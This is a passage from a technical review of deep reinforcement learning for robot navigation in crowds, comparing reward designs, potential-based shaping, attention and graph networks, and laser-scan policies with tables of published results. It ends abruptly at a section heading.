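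They then compared the policies on 200 random cases, each paired with its mirror image so that neither side had an advantage. For each kind of encounter, they counted the trajectories that broke the left-handed or the right-handed rules for more than half a second. The table gives the right-handed share, so 50% means no preference.

| Agents | Policy | Passing, % | Crossing, % | Overtaking, % | Mean extra time, s |
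|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ORCA | 55 | 49 | 50 | 0.46 |
| 2 | CADRL | 63 | 62 | 57 | 0.25 |
| 2 | SA-CADRL, no norm reward | 90 | 68 | 37 | 0.27 |
| 2 | SA-CADRL, right-handed | 98 | 85 | 83 | 0.31 |
| 2 | SA-CADRL, left-handed | 2 | 15 | 14 | 0.30 |
| 4 | ORCA | 54 | 50 | 52 | 0.86 |
| 4 | CADRL | 69 | 59 | 54 | 0.41 |
| 4 | SA-CADRL, no norm reward | 67 | 67 | 38 | 0.44 |
| 4 | SA-CADRL, right-handed | 88 | 71 | 70 | 0.46 |
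| 4 | SA-CADRL, left-handed | 17 | 33 | 27 | 0.49 |

With two agents, the policy without a norm reward already passed on the right in 90% of cases, so the 98% with the reward is a small gain. The policy without the reward also overtook on the right, which mixes the two sets of rules. The norm reward's effect is clearer in right-handed overtaking, which rose from 37% to 83%, and in the left-handed policy, which almost completely reversed the passing preference.

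The norm increased extra time by about 20% with two agents, or around 0.05 s per trip. With four agents the increase was smaller, at 5% to 11%, but compliance fell to 88% for passing and about 70% for the other two. This is probably partly because the penalty depends only on the closest neighbour, so keeping right of one person can mean being on the wrong side of the next.

Another weakness of the compliance figures is that the test uses the same zones as the reward, so it measures how well the policy learned its training rule, not whether a person would recognise the robot's behaviour as keeping right. Chen and colleagues later tried the right-handed policy on a campus robot.

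### Paying for progress

Progress rewards reward the robot for every metre it gets closer to its goal. One such reward let Liu and colleagues train without demonstrations in 2020. The 2025 survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* lists progress rewards as a common mechanism.

Hosseini Semnani and colleagues used a progress reward to train GA3C-CADRL without its imitation stage, and called the result GA3C-CADRL-NSL, for "no supervised learning". The agent earns 0.08 for each metre it moves closer to its goal and loses 0.08 for each metre it moves away. An 8 m trip therefore earns 0.64 for progress, before discounting, plus 1 for reaching the goal. The researchers also raised the collision penalty to 1 and replaced the comfort term with 10d − 1 for gaps d under 0.1 m. Training began with two agents, moved on to four, eight and ten, and took about 1.8 million episodes, or 35 hours.

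The new policy, GA3C-CADRL-NSL, collided less often than the old one, GA3C-CADRL, but got stuck more often. With ten agents in an 8 m square, the old policy failed in 40% of 50 test cases, 30% through collisions and 10% because an agent got stuck. The new policy failed in 22%, all because an agent got stuck. With 16 agents, the old policy failed in 82% of cases and the new one in 84%, but the share that ended in a collision was 74% for the old policy and 4% for the new one. That is a large improvement for a robot moving around people. Hosseini Semnani and colleagues attribute the change to the higher collision penalty, but the progress reward, comfort term and training schedule changed at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

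The progress reward also didn't help in situations that training had left out. An agent with no neighbours wandered around its starting point, because every training episode had included at least one other agent.

### When a progress reward leaves the best policy alone

Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it can fail badly. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 m radius around the start. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a simple version of the problem. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step towards the goal gives a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give 2 − 1 = 1 in total. The agent can repeat this forever, so it can collect more reward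 by never reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for every situation, and adds

F = γ · Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor per step. Every policy that was best before the addition is still best after it, and the addition creates no new best policies.

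When the discounted F is summed over a whole run, the intermediate potentials cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the potential at the end, which the designer sets to zero, minus the potential at the start. The start is the same whatever the agent does, so the total shaping reward is the same for every policy. As Klassen's slides show, the value of every move in a given situation falls by the same Φ, so the ranking of the moves doesn't change. This holds for any policy, so policies that were nearly the best stay nearly the best.

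A good potential is an estimate of the true value, because the agent then has little left to learn. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial values include the potential. CADRL's training on ORCA trajectories similarly gave the network a rough estimate of the value before reinforcement learning began.

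With the potential −w · distance, where w is the reward per metre, the shaping reward is w · (old distance − γ · new distance). Hosseini Semnani and colleagues left out the γ, as did Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*. Their progress rewards still avoid the cyclist's problem, because the penalty for a step back cancels the reward for a step forward. But leaving out γ adds a penalty of (1 − γ) · w · new distance at every step, so the robot loses more reward the farther it is from its goal.

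In the setup of Soualhi and colleagues, γ is 0.99, w is 1 and the goal reward is 10. For a robot 5 m from its goal with 20 steps to go, a one-step delay lowers the return by about 0.08 through discounting and by about another 0.05 because of the missing γ. The best policy under this reward is therefore somewhat hastier than it would be without shaping. The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged also requires the potential to be zero wherever a run ends, including in a collision, and distance to the goal doesn't meet this condition.

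Such shortcuts are normal in robotics. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, reports that most successful robot learning has used simpler, direct shaping without the guarantee. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note that the guarantee is for a single agent. In self-play the other agents are learning too, so shaping might influence which passing convention the agents settle on.

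Some recent rewards depart further from the potential-based form. In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026), the robot receives 4 per metre of progress, but only while it is at least 0.25 m from everyone. Any closer, it receives 10 · (d − 0.25) instead, where d is its distance in metres to the nearest person. Every step also subtracts 0.025. A robot that passes someone too closely therefore loses its progress reward as well as receiving the comfort penalty, so its total reward falls by more than the comfort term alone.

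The formula also has a loophole like the one the cyclist exploited. If the robot backs up by 0.2 m and ends 0.24 m from someone, it gets a penalty of 0.125 but none for the lost progress. If it then returns to where it was, out of the comfort zone, it gets a reward of 0.8 less 0.025, so the loop yields a net reward of 0.65. This requires a person standing in the right place, so a trained policy may never find it, but an exact potential would rule it out.

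### Speed and direction

The standard reward gives a robot the same comfort penalty at a gap of 0.15 m whether it is moving slowly past someone or heading straight at them at high speed. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) instead uses a penalty that grows with the robot's own speed and doubles at a reference speed.

Maddumage and colleagues give each person a penalty zone that stretches in the direction of the person's velocity relative to the robot. When the relative velocity is zero, the zone extends 0.2 m beyond contact, as in the standard reward. To set the amount of stretching, they considered two agents of 0.5 m radius walking towards each other at 1.5 m/s each, who would need about 2.5 m to stop in time. Applying their formula to this case gives a penalty that starts at a gap of about 3.2 m and reaches 0.24, close to the full collision penalty, at 2.5 m.

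The formula also narrows the zone at the sides as relative speed rises. In the same example, it extends only 0.04 m sideways instead of 0.2 m. A robot could rush past someone's shoulder at a gap of 0.1 m without penalty, where the standard reward would subtract 0.05 per step. For a person walking past, it seems the zone should widen with speed instead.

They trained four policies with the new reward and, for comparison, with the standard one, among five ORCA pedestrians who did not always perceive the robot, and ran 500 test cases at each of four crowd sizes. With 20 people, the new reward raised SARL's success rate from 44% to 59% and an LSTM policy's from 34% to 42%. CADRL's success rate barely changed. The success rate of SOADRL, which has an extra input for static obstacles, fell from 34% to 25%. Further training among obstacles helped SOADRL in smaller crowds, but with 20 people it still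 did slightly worse with the new reward than with the standard one.

The second measure was the minimum time to collision, which is how soon the robot would hit someone if everyone kept their current velocity. With 20 people, SARL's average rose from 3.29 s to 3.80 s and CADRL's from 3.60 s to 4.31 s, while the LSTM policy's fell slightly, from 2.84 s to 2.74 s. The new reward directly penalises fast approaches, so a longer time to collision is close to what it trains for. The longer times are therefore weaker evidence of comfort than the gains in success rate are of safety.

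Soualhi and colleagues independently tested the relative-velocity reward on two other policies among 15 ORCA pedestrians. Compared with a reward that had no social term, it lowered the corridor success rate of the attention-graph policy that Liu and colleagues published in 2022 from 72% to 59%, and raised that of a policy called MultiSoc from 60% to 77%. Whether the reward helps or harms can therefore depend on the policy, so a result for a single policy is weak evidence about the reward in general.

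Their own reward draws on proxemics, the anthropologist Edward Hall's theory of the distances people keep from one another. They surround each person with a smooth penalty that is highest at the person and fades over about 2.6 m. C is the average of this penalty over the robot's surroundings, with more weight on nearby points, and the reward at each step is −15 times the change in C. In the corridor, this reward gave the highest success rate of the four for both policies, 74% for the attention-graph policy and 80% for MultiSoc. In circle crossing with the attention-graph policy, the average closest distance to a person rose from 0.48 m to 0.65 m, and the trip took about half a second longer. They measured comfort in successful runs only, and each figure is an average over three training runs.

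The comfort reward is a change in a quantity, which makes it almost a potential-based shaping term. An exact shaping term would leave the best policy unchanged, but a comfort reward is meant to make the robot prefer a different route. The robot loses reward as it approaches someone and regains nearly all of it as it leaves. Because the reward omits γ, an extra penalty of 0.15 · C per step remains. The measured gains may come partly from that penalty and partly from faster learning in a training run that stopped well short of the best policy.

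### Is it enough to specify what not to do?

The passing-side experiments support the claim that Chen and colleagues made in 2017, but under favourable conditions. Passing on the left was as quick as passing on the right, so a crude penalty could decide between them. In most social preferences, the options take different amounts of time. Passing behind a person, for example, usually takes longer than passing in front, so the penalty for passing in front has to be large enough to outweigh the delay.

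Soualhi and colleagues tried to teach a preference of this kind. They shaped the cost around each person according to the person's walking direction, then measured how much of the robot's intrusion within 0.45 m was in front of the person rather than behind. With the attention-graph policy, 52% was in front, compared with 51% for a round cost. MultiSoc gave 48% for both. The directional cost taught no directional preference, and it made things worse overall. The attention-graph policy spent 11.7% of its time within 0.45 m of someone, compared with 6.6% with the round cost. Soualhi and colleagues attribute this to abrupt changes in the penalty as people turn, which make it harder to learn from. The refund described above could be another cause, since a robot that cuts in front of someone gets its penalty back once it is past.

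Designers also often discover what to penalize only after watching the robot do it. In the 2016 work on CADRL, agents frequently headed straight for their goals and left the other agent to yield, because the standard reward had no term for inconsiderate behavior. Chen and colleagues then added the penalty for making the other agent late, a change they describe as crucial. Later rewards have added penalties for turning quickly, approaching at speed and hitting people rather than objects, and each one needs a weight.

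A robot that stands still also breaks none of these rules. The stuck agents of Hosseini Semnani and colleagues had largely learned not to collide, but they still did not reach their goals. When Soualhi and colleagues increased the weight on their comfort term, the robot kept further away from people up to a point, but beyond it the robot started to refuse gaps it could have used and the success rate fell. The prohibitions work only when balanced with a positive reward for progress, and the claim gives no way to set that balance.

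It is also unclear whether these terms measure comfort. *KinematicRL* (2026) calls interpersonal distance a "practical geometric surrogate for human comfort". Soualhi and colleagues leave a study of human preferences to future work.

### Rewards learned from preferences

In preference-based reinforcement learning, the designer trains a network to produce the reward instead of writing it by hand. A judge compares pairs of short trajectories, and the network learns to give the preferred one in each pair a higher total reward. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to crowd navigation, with rules in place of a human judge.

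One method learns its reward from a fixed dataset of 500,000 simulated steps among six ORCA pedestrians, collected with a mediocre policy that succeeded 76.2% of the time. It samples 2,000 pairs of 15-step segments from this data. If only one segment in a pair contains a collision, the collision-free one gets a preference of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Otherwise, the segment that made more progress towards the goal gets 0.7 and the other 0.3. The share of time each segment spent in a danger zone around a person then shifts these numbers by at most 0.1. A transformer, a network that can weigh the steps of a sequence against one another, learns a reward that reproduces the preferences. An offline learning method then trains the policy on the stored data without further trial and error.

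The learned reward was compared with a handwritten one and one learned from human-labelled preferences, using three offline learning methods and 500 test cases. The table gives the success rates.

| Offline method | Handwritten reward, % | Human-labelled preferences, % | SPLC, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| CQL | 36.4 | 82.6 | 95.4 |
| TD3BC | 82.4 | 62.2 | 90.6 |

The results depend heavily on the offline method. With IQL, all three rewards are within about 1.5 points of one another, and the large gains appear only with the two methods that did badly on the handwritten reward. SPLC seems more robust than the other rewards to the choice of method, which helps anyone who can't try them all. In a demonstration, the policy trained with IQL also guided a small robot past five people without a collision.

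But SPLC still depends on handwritten rules, which now set the labels and cover collisions, progress and closeness in a fixed order of importance. Since the danger-zone share can shift a label by no more than 0.1, it can never reverse a preference based on progress. A segment in which the robot gets one centimetre further while crowding someone throughout is still preferred to one in which it keeps its distance. SPLC outperformed the human-labelled reward, but the tests measured only success, collisions, timeouts and travel time, most of which the rules reward directly, so this lead isn't evidence that SPLC captures social norms better.

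## How do attention and graph networks take in a whole crowd?

A neural network takes an input of fixed size, but the number of people around a robot changes from one moment to the next. CADRL handled this by judging each move against one neighbour at a time, and GA3C-CADRL processed the neighbours in order of distance. Distance is only a rough guide to who matters, because someone four metres ahead and heading for the robot's path matters more than someone a metre behind and walking away. Attention networks instead learn to score how much each person matters, and use the scores as weights when combining the information about everyone.

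### SARL, step by step

Most later designs start from SARL, the value network that Chen and colleagues built in 2018. It replaces CADRL's network in the one-step lookahead. A fuller version, LM-SARL, also gives the network a small map of each person's surroundings.

The input describes the robot with five numbers: its distance to the goal, preferred speed, radius and two velocity components. It describes each person with seven: position, velocity, radius, distance from the robot, and the sum of the person's and robot's radii. LM-SARL also uses a local map for each person, a grid of 4 × 4 cells centred on them, each 1 m wide. Each cell holds the number of other people in it and the sum of their velocities, so the map adds 48 numbers per person. The map is a shortcut that avoids treating every pair of people separately, which would mean 10 pairs in a crowd of five and 190 in a crowd of 20.

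The network then does the same calculation for every person i, with the same weights each time:

eᵢ = φ(robot, person i, map i)

hᵢ = ψ(eᵢ)

αᵢ = score(eᵢ, average of all the e's)

The embedding eᵢ is a list of 100 numbers that describes the encounter between the robot and person i, and hᵢ condenses it to 50. The attention score αᵢ is a single number. Because it also depends on the average embedding, the same person can score differently in different crowds. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the weighted sum of the h's is the crowd summary c:

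wᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ)

c = Σᵢ wᵢ · hᵢ

The last part of the network takes the robot's five numbers and the 50 numbers in c, and outputs the value.

The table works through the softmax for three people, with made-up scores.

| Person | Score α | exp(α) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m ahead, heading for the robot's path | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| 2 m to the side, walking alongside | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
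| 1 m behind, walking away | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

If one of the 50 numbers in h is 0.9 for the first person, 0.2 for the second and 0.1 for the third, the corresponding number in the crowd summary is 0.66, where a plain average would give 0.4. The order in which people are listed doesn't affect the summary, which has 50 numbers however many people there are.

The weights are relative to the other people in view, though. If a fourth person arrives with a score of 2, the first person's weight falls from 0.665 to 0.40, although they are still heading for the robot's path. If only one person is in view, their weight is 1 even if they are harmless. The network therefore has to use h to represent how dangerous each person is.

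Chen and colleagues show the learned scores in one scene with five people. The person farthest away had the lowest score, and someone fairly near but walking away also scored low. The closest person scored high, but another person, who was likely to come closest to the robot within the next few steps, scored highest.

### How SARL did against other learned policies

Chen and colleagues compared their networks with their own versions of CADRL and of a policy that processes the neighbours with an LSTM, with the same planning part in each. The table gives the results over 500 circle crossings with an invisible robot.

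| Policy | Success, % | Collisions, % | Mean time, s | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 78 | 22 | 10.80 | 0.222 |
| LSTM | 95 | 3 | 11.82 | 0.279 |
| SARL | 100 | 0 | 10.55 | 0.338 |
| LM-SARL | 100 | 0 | 10.46 | 0.342 |

All of CADRL's failures were collisions, which fits the known weakness of the worst-neighbour rule. The LSTM policy was much safer but slow, and in the example trajectories it nearly stopped to let the crowd pass.

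The local map added very little. When the simulated people couldn't see the robot, the map shortened the average trip by 0.09 s. When they could, LM-SARL succeeded in 100% of runs and SARL in 99%, with almost identical times. Chen and colleagues suggest that people affect one another only now and then, so the benefit is small when averaged over a whole run. In one scene where two people were about to cross the robot's path, SARL slowed down and waited, while LM-SARL turned to pass behind them. That may be a real difference, but it couldn't have shown up in this test's success rate because SARL almost never failed.

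The 100% success rate also relied on the simulator supplying people's true next positions during training, which a robot in the real world wouldn't have. When Chen and colleagues retrained LM-SARL in 2019 using next positions predicted from constant velocity instead, it succeeded in 90% of runs and collided in 9%. Some of the drop may come from the comfort penalty, which the 2018 test had left out. The changed training setup lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points, twice the gap between SARL and the LSTM policy.

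### Linking people to one another

SARL's attention runs only from the robot to each person. But suppose Ann is walking towards Ben, and Ben is about to step aside into the robot's path. Ben's next move depends on Ann, even if she will never come near the robot.

The relational graph policy that Chen and colleagues built in 2019 treats the robot and the people as the nodes of a graph. A learned similarity function, again followed by a softmax, fills in a table A with a row for each agent, and the row says how strongly each of the others influences that agent. Each layer of the network then updates all the agents at once:

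H′ = σ(A · H · W) + H

Here H holds one row of features per agent, W is a learned matrix and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The first layer mixes some of Ann's features into Ben's. The second mixes some of Ben's features, which now include information about Ann, into the robot's. Two layers are enough for the robot's summary to reflect how people influence each other.

A second graph network predicts where everyone will be at the next step. These predictions replace the constant-velocity guess and make the two-step lookahead possible. The table shows what each part added in circle crossings with five people and a robot invisible to them. Figures are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations.

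| Policy | Success, % | Collisions, % | Extra time, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-SARL, constant-velocity guess | 90 ± 2 | 9 ± 2 | 3.15 ± 0.24 |
| Graph, constant-velocity guess | 92 ± 2 | 4 ± 3 | 2.35 ± 0.13 |
| Graph, learned prediction | 93 ± 2 | 3 ± 2 | 2.15 ± 0.13 |
| Graph, learned prediction, two-step lookahead | 96 ± 2 | 2 ± 1 | 1.86 ± 0.07 |

Comparing the top two rows shows the effect of the graph alone. The graph saved 0.8 s per trip, well beyond the variation between training runs, but its two-point gain in success was no larger than that variation. Collisions fell by five points, though most of the runs that no longer ended in a collision seem to have timed out instead. The largest single gain in success came from planning two steps ahead, which doesn't change how the network takes in the crowd.

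### Adding memory

Both SARL and the relational graph take as input the crowd at a single moment. DS-RNN, which Liu and colleagues published in 2020, adds memory through recurrent networks, which carry a summary from one time step to the next. One recurrent network tracks each person's position relative to the robot, using the same weights for everyone. Since the robot observes only people's positions, the policy can use this memory to infer how fast they are moving. Another recurrent network tracks the robot's own velocity. An attention step weighs the people against the robot's motion, and a third recurrent network combines everything and outputs a value and a move, with no lookahead.

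DS-RNN also used a different learning method from SARL, so beating SARL would be weak evidence that its network was better. Liu and colleagues therefore built a control by adding one recurrent network to the end of SARL's, and trained it with the same actor-critic method as DS-RNN, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and the same training settings. They ran 500 test cases in each of six conditions, and DS-RNN had the higher success rate in all six. With 20 people, some standing in groups, its average successful trip took 15.5 s against the control's 25.6 s. With five people and an all-round view, the control was slightly faster, at 11.0 s against 11.8 s.

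This is decent evidence that splitting the memory into parts helps when the scene is crowded or the view is limited. It is weaker evidence for the graph that inspired the design, because Liu and colleagues left out the links between people and note that a network built from the full graph performed very similarly. DS-RNN didn't fully solve the problem of varying crowd sizes, since each network was trained for a fixed number of people.

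### Feeding in predicted paths

Two years later, the same group restored the links between people (Liu et al., 2022), using one attention network to weigh people against one another and another to weigh the results against the robot. A mask sets the weight of anyone the robot can't see to zero, so the number of people can change during a run.

The network also receives a forecast of each person's next five positions. The reward function subtracts 20/2ᵏ if the robot overlaps the position someone is predicted to occupy k steps ahead, which is 10 for the next step and 0.625 for the fifth. Only the largest penalty counts. The robot therefore loses reward for cutting across someone's predicted path before it gets close to them.

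The test crowds had up to 20 people in a 12 m square. The robot could see 5 m and was invisible to the people around it. People in the varied crowd, unlike those in the uniform crowd, differed in size and speed and sometimes changed their goals. The table gives results from 500 test cases for each type of crowd.

| Policy | Success, varied crowd, % | Time spent intruding, varied crowd, % | Success, uniform crowd, % |
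|---|---|---|---|
| DS-RNN | 64 | 23.9 | 67 |
| New network, no forecast | 67 | 16.1 | 82 |
| Learned forecast, no attention between people | 77 | 8.2 | 82 |
| New network, constant-velocity forecast | 87 | 7.0 | 94 |
| New network, learned forecast | 89 | 4.2 | 94 |
| New network, true future paths | 90 | 1.7 | 94 |

With the learned forecast, attention between people added 12 points in both crowds, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that DS-RNN's full graph made no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier tests used crowds that were sparse or mostly standing still, where people's effects on one another hardly matter.

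The forecast added about 20 points in the varied crowd and 12 in the uniform one. Assuming that everyone keeps their velocity did nearly as well as a learned predictor, and knowing the true future added only one more point. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the simulated people, since ORCA agents walk in straight lines when nobody is near. The forecast changed both the network's input and the reward, so the test can't show which change helped. The intrusion measure also counts the same overlaps that the reward penalises.

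### Transformers and furniture

A transformer's core operation is to weigh every person against every other, and several policies since 2023 are called transformers. They differ mainly in how they handle time. The network in *Robot Crowd Navigation in Dynamic Environment with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has one attention encoder that compares people at the same moment and another that follows each person through time. In *Spatio-Temporal Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Crowd Navigation*, He, Fu and colleagues (2023) argue that such separate modules make poor use of the information, so they merge the spatial and temporal features before passing them to the transformer.

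*HEIGHT* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) extended the 2022 design to rooms with walls and furniture. Two attention networks still process the information about people, and a small convolutional network now condenses a point cloud of the static obstacles. A recurrent network then combines both with the robot's state. The researchers reason that the robot has to treat people and obstacles differently because a person may move out of the way and a wall won't.

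They trained all the learned policies for the same number of steps with the same PPO settings, and tested them on the same 500 episodes with 5 to 9 people and 8 to 12 obstacles. HEIGHT succeeded in 88% of runs. A graph network that used the same attention weights for every kind of interaction succeeded in 86%, and DS-RNN, which represents walls as groups of circles, in 80%. They also retrained HEIGHT with parts removed:

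| Attention in the network | Success, % | Collisions with people, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 41 |
| Robot to people only | 85 | 13 |
| Between people only | 87 | 10 |
| Both | 88 | 8 |

Attention improved results greatly, but the choice of form mattered very little. A third attention network, between obstacles and people, brought no improvement. The gaps of one or two points are about what chance would produce over 500 episodes. They are also a little less reliable because Liu and colleagues tested the last five saved versions of each policy and reported the one with the highest success rate. With 10 to 14 people, the lead over the shared-weight graph widened to six points, so separate treatment may matter more in denser crowds.

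### Leaving people out

A softmax never gives anyone a weight of exactly zero, so a SARL robot in a large crowd always spreads some attention over people who don't matter. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2027), in *TASC*, use a module adapted from an earlier policy, MODSRL, to drop anyone whose score is more than one standard deviation below the average. In the three-person example, the average score is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so the cut-off is 0.18. The module drops the person walking away, who has a score of 0, and the other two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

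A parallel layer has a cut-off of three standard deviations. This cut-off can't exclude anyone in a crowd of ten or fewer, so in these tests the layer works as ordinary attention. The module then averages the outputs of the two layers.

The network computes the scores from a description of each person that includes their time to collision, which is the gap between robot and person divided by the speed at which it is closing. A 2 m gap closing at 1 m/s gives a time of 2 s. The reward also penalises the robot when the smallest time to collision falls below 2.5 s.

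Malmir and colleagues tested the policy in 10,000 episodes for each crowd size, among simulated pedestrians who followed a social-force model and sometimes stopped at random. They also changed parts of the trained policy without retraining it, and separately retrained it without time to collision, with four training runs for each variant. The table gives success rates.

| Policy | 5 people, % | 7 people, % | 10 people, % |
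|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.4 | 89.2 | 78.8 |
| Selection switched off after training | 93.0 | 88.8 | 78.4 |
| Time to collision blanked out after training | 70.3 | 58.4 | 41.7 |
| Retrained with time to collision | 92.4 | 88.1 | 78.6 |
| Retrained without time to collision | 88.2 | 83.3 | 72.0 |

Switching off the selection changed almost nothing, so leaving people out seems unnecessary in crowds of this size. The selection could still have helped during training, but testing this would require a comparison with a model retrained without it.

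Blanking out time to collision in a trained policy lowered its performance by 37 points with ten people, but a policy trained without that input was only about 7 points worse. A policy does badly when it loses an input it has learned to rely on, whereas one trained without the input can work out much of the same information from positions and velocities. Switching off part of a trained network can therefore make that part seem much more valuable than it is.

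### How much of the gain comes from the architecture?

The HEIGHT tests show that a network with attention can do far better than one without. The evidence that each new design improves on the last is much weaker, because their ranking can change when someone else trains them.

Zhou and Garcke (2024), in *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs*, trained SARL and the relational graph policy in one setting, with five people walking and two standing, and tested them on 1,000 cases. With five people walking, the relational graph policy was slightly faster in successful runs, at 10.2 s against SARL's 10.6 s. But it spent about ten times as much of its time too close to people, and it did worse on a measure of travel time that adds penalties for collisions and discomfort, at 12.6 s against 10.9 s. In the 2019 comparison, it had been both faster and safer.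 Zhou and Garcke attribute its worse results to fixed, rule-based weights in the graph, but the relational graph policy learns its weights from data, so the cause is more likely something else in the training or the setting.

Flaws in the simulator can also inflate success rates. The 2022 test environment let the robot leave the 12 m square and go round the crowd. According to *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, the policy with the constant-velocity forecast did this in 16.1% of its successful runs. After retraining with walls around the square, that policy succeeded in 74.5% of runs instead of the reported 87%. A diffusion policy with a similar attention network succeeded in 73.7% of runs when it planned one move at a time and 84.7% when it planned five. The gain came from changing the form of the policy's output, since the way it takes in the crowd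 stayed the same.

A shared training method makes comparisons fairer, and *HEIGHT* and *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) both train all their learned policies with PPO. But this can put older designs at a disadvantage. SARL was built to score situations for a lookahead, so a version trained with PPO is not quite the same method, and its result reflects SARL's network more than the original method. Training conditions can also favour the newer design. The transformer in *KinematicRL*, trained with four to six people, outperformed SARL only in crowds of more than nine. The same tests found that varying the number of people during training was crucial. Varying their speeds also helped, probably because it gave the attention network more distinct patterns of movement to learn from.

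Malmir and colleagues list success rates for six earlier policies beside their own but warn readers not to treat them as a ranking, because the simulated people, robots and rooms all differ. The warning seems right, and it applies to most such tables. Even when policies are tested in the same setting, 500 successes in 500 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, so the five-person circle crossing has little power to distinguish between good policies.

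### Do the weights explain the robot's choices?

Attention weights are appealing because they seem to show which people the robot is responding to, but a few sensible-looking scenes are weak evidence that the weights explain what it did. In one simulated crossing, Malmir and colleagues recorded a weight of about 0.63 for the person blocking the route and between 0.03 and 0.16 for everyone else. After the robot had crossed, no weight was above 0.30. This looks sensible, as did the five-person scene from SARL.

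A person's influence on the crowd summary depends on their weight multiplied by their features h. If one person has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 for some feature, they contribute 0.09 to that feature in the summary. Another person with a weight of only 0.1 but a value of 2.0 contributes 0.20, which is more than twice as much. A SARL robot also compares many candidate moves before choosing one. *IR-SIM* (2026) reports that the standard code runs the value network 81 times per decision. Each predicted situation has its own set of weights, so one set can't show why the chosen move beat the other 80.

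Attention weights can also be based on human gaze. *Robot Navigation in Crowds by Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) trained a separate network to predict where people look when they walk through a crowd, and used its output as the attention weights of a navigation policy. The policy outperformed earlier methods on recorded pedestrian trajectories, so human-like attention can be useful to a robot. This doesn't show that a policy that learns its own weights ends up with human-like ones.

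A more direct check would be to remove one person from the scene and see whether the robot's move changes. Malmir and colleagues came close to this when they switched off the selection, which brought back people the policy had been ignoring. Success barely changed, but those people had the lowest scores, so their weights were small even after they came back. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the person with the largest weight is the one the robot is avoiding.

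## Can a robot learn to avoid people straight from laser scans?

SARL and most of its successors start from a list of the people nearby, with each person's position and often their velocity and size. A simulator supplies that list directly. On a real robot, a detector has to find the people in the sensor data, and a tracker has to follow each of them over time and estimate their velocity. Roboticists call policies that need such a list agent-level. A sensor-level policy needs no detector or tracker. Its input is the raw output of a laser scanner, which is the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, whether that surface is a person, a wall or a bin.

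Sensor-level policies can learn to avoid collisions well in simulation. It is harder to teach them to treat people differently from furniture.

### From three scans to a velocity

In *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Long, Fan and colleagues (2017) trained a sensor-level policy that lets groups of robots avoid one another without communicating. They argued that detection and tracking take a lot of computation and make the system less robust to perception errors.

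The robot's scanner covers the 180° in front of it and measures 512 distances of up to 4 m. The policy takes the three latest scans, the distance and direction of the goal, and the robot's forward and turning speeds, which makes 1,540 numbers. One scan shows where surfaces are, and three scans taken 0.1 s apart also show how they move relative to the robot. The network has to learn by itself to subtract the robot's own motion. For example, the distance straight ahead might read 2.00 m, then 1.85 m, then 1.70 m while the robot drives at 0.5 m/s. The robot's motion accounts for 0.05 m of each 0.15 m drop, so whatever is ahead is approaching at 1 m/s.

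Two convolutional layers slide small filters along the scans, so the network can recognise the same pattern of distances in any direction. Two further layers combine the result with the goal and the robot's speeds. The network outputs a forward speed between 0 and 1 m/s and a turning rate of up to 1 radian (57°) per second either way. The robot can't reverse, because the scanner doesn't cover the area behind it. Both outputs can take any value in their ranges, whereas GA3C-CADRL chooses among 11 fixed moves. During training, the robot draws its command from a bell curve around the output, so it keeps trying slightly different moves.

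The reward is 15 for reaching the goal, −15 for a collision and 2.5 for each metre of progress, with a small penalty for turning quickly. It has no term for keeping a comfortable distance from people.

### One policy for 58 robots

All the robots in the simulator run the same policy, and their experience goes into a single update by PPO, the actor-critic method that Liu and colleagues later used for DS-RNN. Each round collects about 8,000 steps with the current policy, then adjusts the network to increase the sum over those steps of

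[π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)] · A − β · KL

Here π_old and π_new are the probabilities the policy gives to move a after observation o, before and after the adjustment. A is the advantage, which is how far the result of the move exceeded the critic's estimate. KL measures how much the policy's probabilities have changed overall, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized.

If a move beat the estimate by 2, making it 10% more probable raises the first term from 2 to 2.2, and making it ten times as probable would raise it to 20. But the old policy collected the data, so they give little evidence of how a very different policy would perform. The KL term therefore penalizes large changes, and the procedure ends a round's policy update early if the change far exceeds a set target.

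Training had two stages. In the first, 20 robots drove between random points on an empty floor. In the second, 58 robots trained at once in seven layouts, including a circle crossing and a floor with randomly placed obstacles. Training in this order earned higher rewards than training from scratch for the same number of rounds. The roughly 600 rounds took 12 hours on a desktop computer and covered about 4.8 million steps, or 130 hours of driving.

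### The comparison with ORCA

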